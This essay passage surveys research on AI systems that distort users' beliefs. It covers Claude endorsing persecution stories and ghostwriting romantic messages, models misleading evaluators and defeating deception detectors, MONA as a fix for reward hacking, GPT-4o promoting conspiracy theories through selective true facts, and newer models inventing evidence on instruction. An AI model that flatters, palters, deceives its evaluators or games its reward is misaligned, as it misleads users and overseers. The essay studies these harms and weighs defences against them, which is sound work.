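Records of real conversations are better suited to finding such cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for what they call "situational disempowerment", interactions that could lead people to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This definition concerns what happens to the user, so it applies whether or not the AI was planning anything.

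The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seem to have sent these messages as written. A few later expressed regret, and one said "it wasn't me".

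These are mostly estimates of potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. They also don't show that the AI was the cause. Someone who already believes in a conspiracy against them may ask a chatbot to confirm it, and might have found confirmation elsewhere. Still, the pattern fits what we would expect from approval-based training. In user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

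Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The people submitting feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

### Measuring effects on people

A developer worried about planned manipulation might search a model's written reasoning for schemes, or its internal activity for signs of deception. These checks are worthwhile because a model that plans could behave well whenever it suspected a test. But they will miss manipulation that is a learned habit, because it involves no scheme. Wen's models misled evaluators while the detection method did little better than guessing. When Williams's model wrote out its reasoning, it mostly said its bad advice was for the user's own good.

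Developers therefore need to measure how their systems affect people. Regulators would need the same information wherever the law covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. Approval is the wrong measure. It misled OpenAI about the GPT-4o update, and in Claude's feedback data, users rated the worrying conversations more highly than others. A more useful trial would resemble Conlon and Schwardmann's, with a group that uses no AI, a record of each person's initial leaning, and a real decision as the outcome, but it should follow people for longer than an afternoon. Rare harms need a different method, such as searching real conversations and then asking the people involved, with their permission, how things turned out.

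### Short-horizon training

*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning over several steps credits a reply with the rewards that follow later as well as the immediate one:

credit = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

A model can therefore learn to do something odd now because it pays off three steps later, even if no human understands why. MONA cuts off the later rewards and replaces them with a judgement made at the time:

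credit = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the reply improved future prospects. The model can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can recognize their value.

In the earlier example about a risky choice, encouragement scored 15 and caution 12 only because of the rating the user gave after taking the risk. MONA leaves out that rating, so caution leads by 7 to 6 before the overseer's approval is counted, and an overseer who dislikes reckless advice would widen the lead. Training would no longer reward the model for changing what the user does to get a better rating afterwards.

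Suppose that congratulating the woman with the tablets earns an immediate reward of 8 and correcting her earns 6. Cutting off later rewards doesn't help here, because the congratulation's advantage is immediate. The outcome depends on the overseer, who has to value the correction 2 points more than the congratulation just to make the totals equal. An overseer who also enjoys agreement, or who has only three minutes to check the facts, won't reliably do that.

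This is more a limit on what MONA is for than a flaw in it. The paper describes the method as trading multi-step reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) for the single-step kind, which it considers easier to address. Flattery is already the single-step kind, and the record so far suggests that it is still hard to address.

### Instructing a model to be accurate

People can restrict what a model may say without knowing whether it plans. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the simplest such restriction. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The table covers three experiments with 2,724 people in all.

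| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them.

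It worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model refused to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the refusals, though their figures imply that the weaker arguments mattered about as much.

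The remaining effect suggests that accurate claims can still mislead. Even without the instruction, most of the model's claims for conspiracy theories were true. It could mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call "paltering", and fact-checkers can't flag a claim that is correct. Fact-checking also can't catch flattery such as "It's great that you're listening to your body", which contains nothing to check.

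An operator who wants to mislead people won't tell the model to be accurate, so this instruction can help against misuse only if developers train something like it into the model. In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories they were told to promote by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but most leading models in early 2026 didn't.

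The false beliefs were also easy to reverse under good conditions. After a second conversation that disclosed the deception and rebutted the AI's false claims, people in the first experiment believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. This supports the view that such influence is correctable. But the correction came immediately and addressed specific claims, and someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for months gets no such debriefing.

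### An AI that neither imitates nor pleases

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more radical change. They argue that developers should stop training AI to imitate or please people, and should build a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own.

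This would remove both sources of influence seen in the experiments on imitation and approval. A Scientist AI would treat the woman's "I feel fine" as evidence about her rather than a cue for a likely or welcome reply. It would report how likely her blood pressure is to be high, given that she feels fine and has stopped her tablets. Its answer would not depend on whether it pleased or annoyed her.

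The oldest objection to such proposals is commercial. People want systems that book flights and write code, so a company that sells only answers may lose to one that sells agents. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks other AI agents' actions before they take them.

A second difficulty is that anyone can use a good predictor to persuade people. An operator could have it predict which of 12 draft messages would most change a listener's mind, then send that one, and would gain more from a better predictor. The British experiments used almost exactly this method, with a reward model that also had no goals.

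Honest answers can also mislead when the system must choose which true things to mention, as the conspiracy experiments showed. Some predictions also affect the outcomes they describe. If the system tells the woman that most people who stop their tablets never start again, she may be less likely to try again. A developer who rewarded the system for predictions that come true would also reward that effect, unless the training scored only predictions that nobody involved could read.

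The guardrail is perhaps the most practical use of the idea, because it only has to judge each reply, for example by estimating how likely the reply is to leave the user with a false belief. But if an agent keeps rewriting a rejected message until one version passes, the process selects for messages whose harm the guardrail underestimates, even if neither system plans to deceive anyone.
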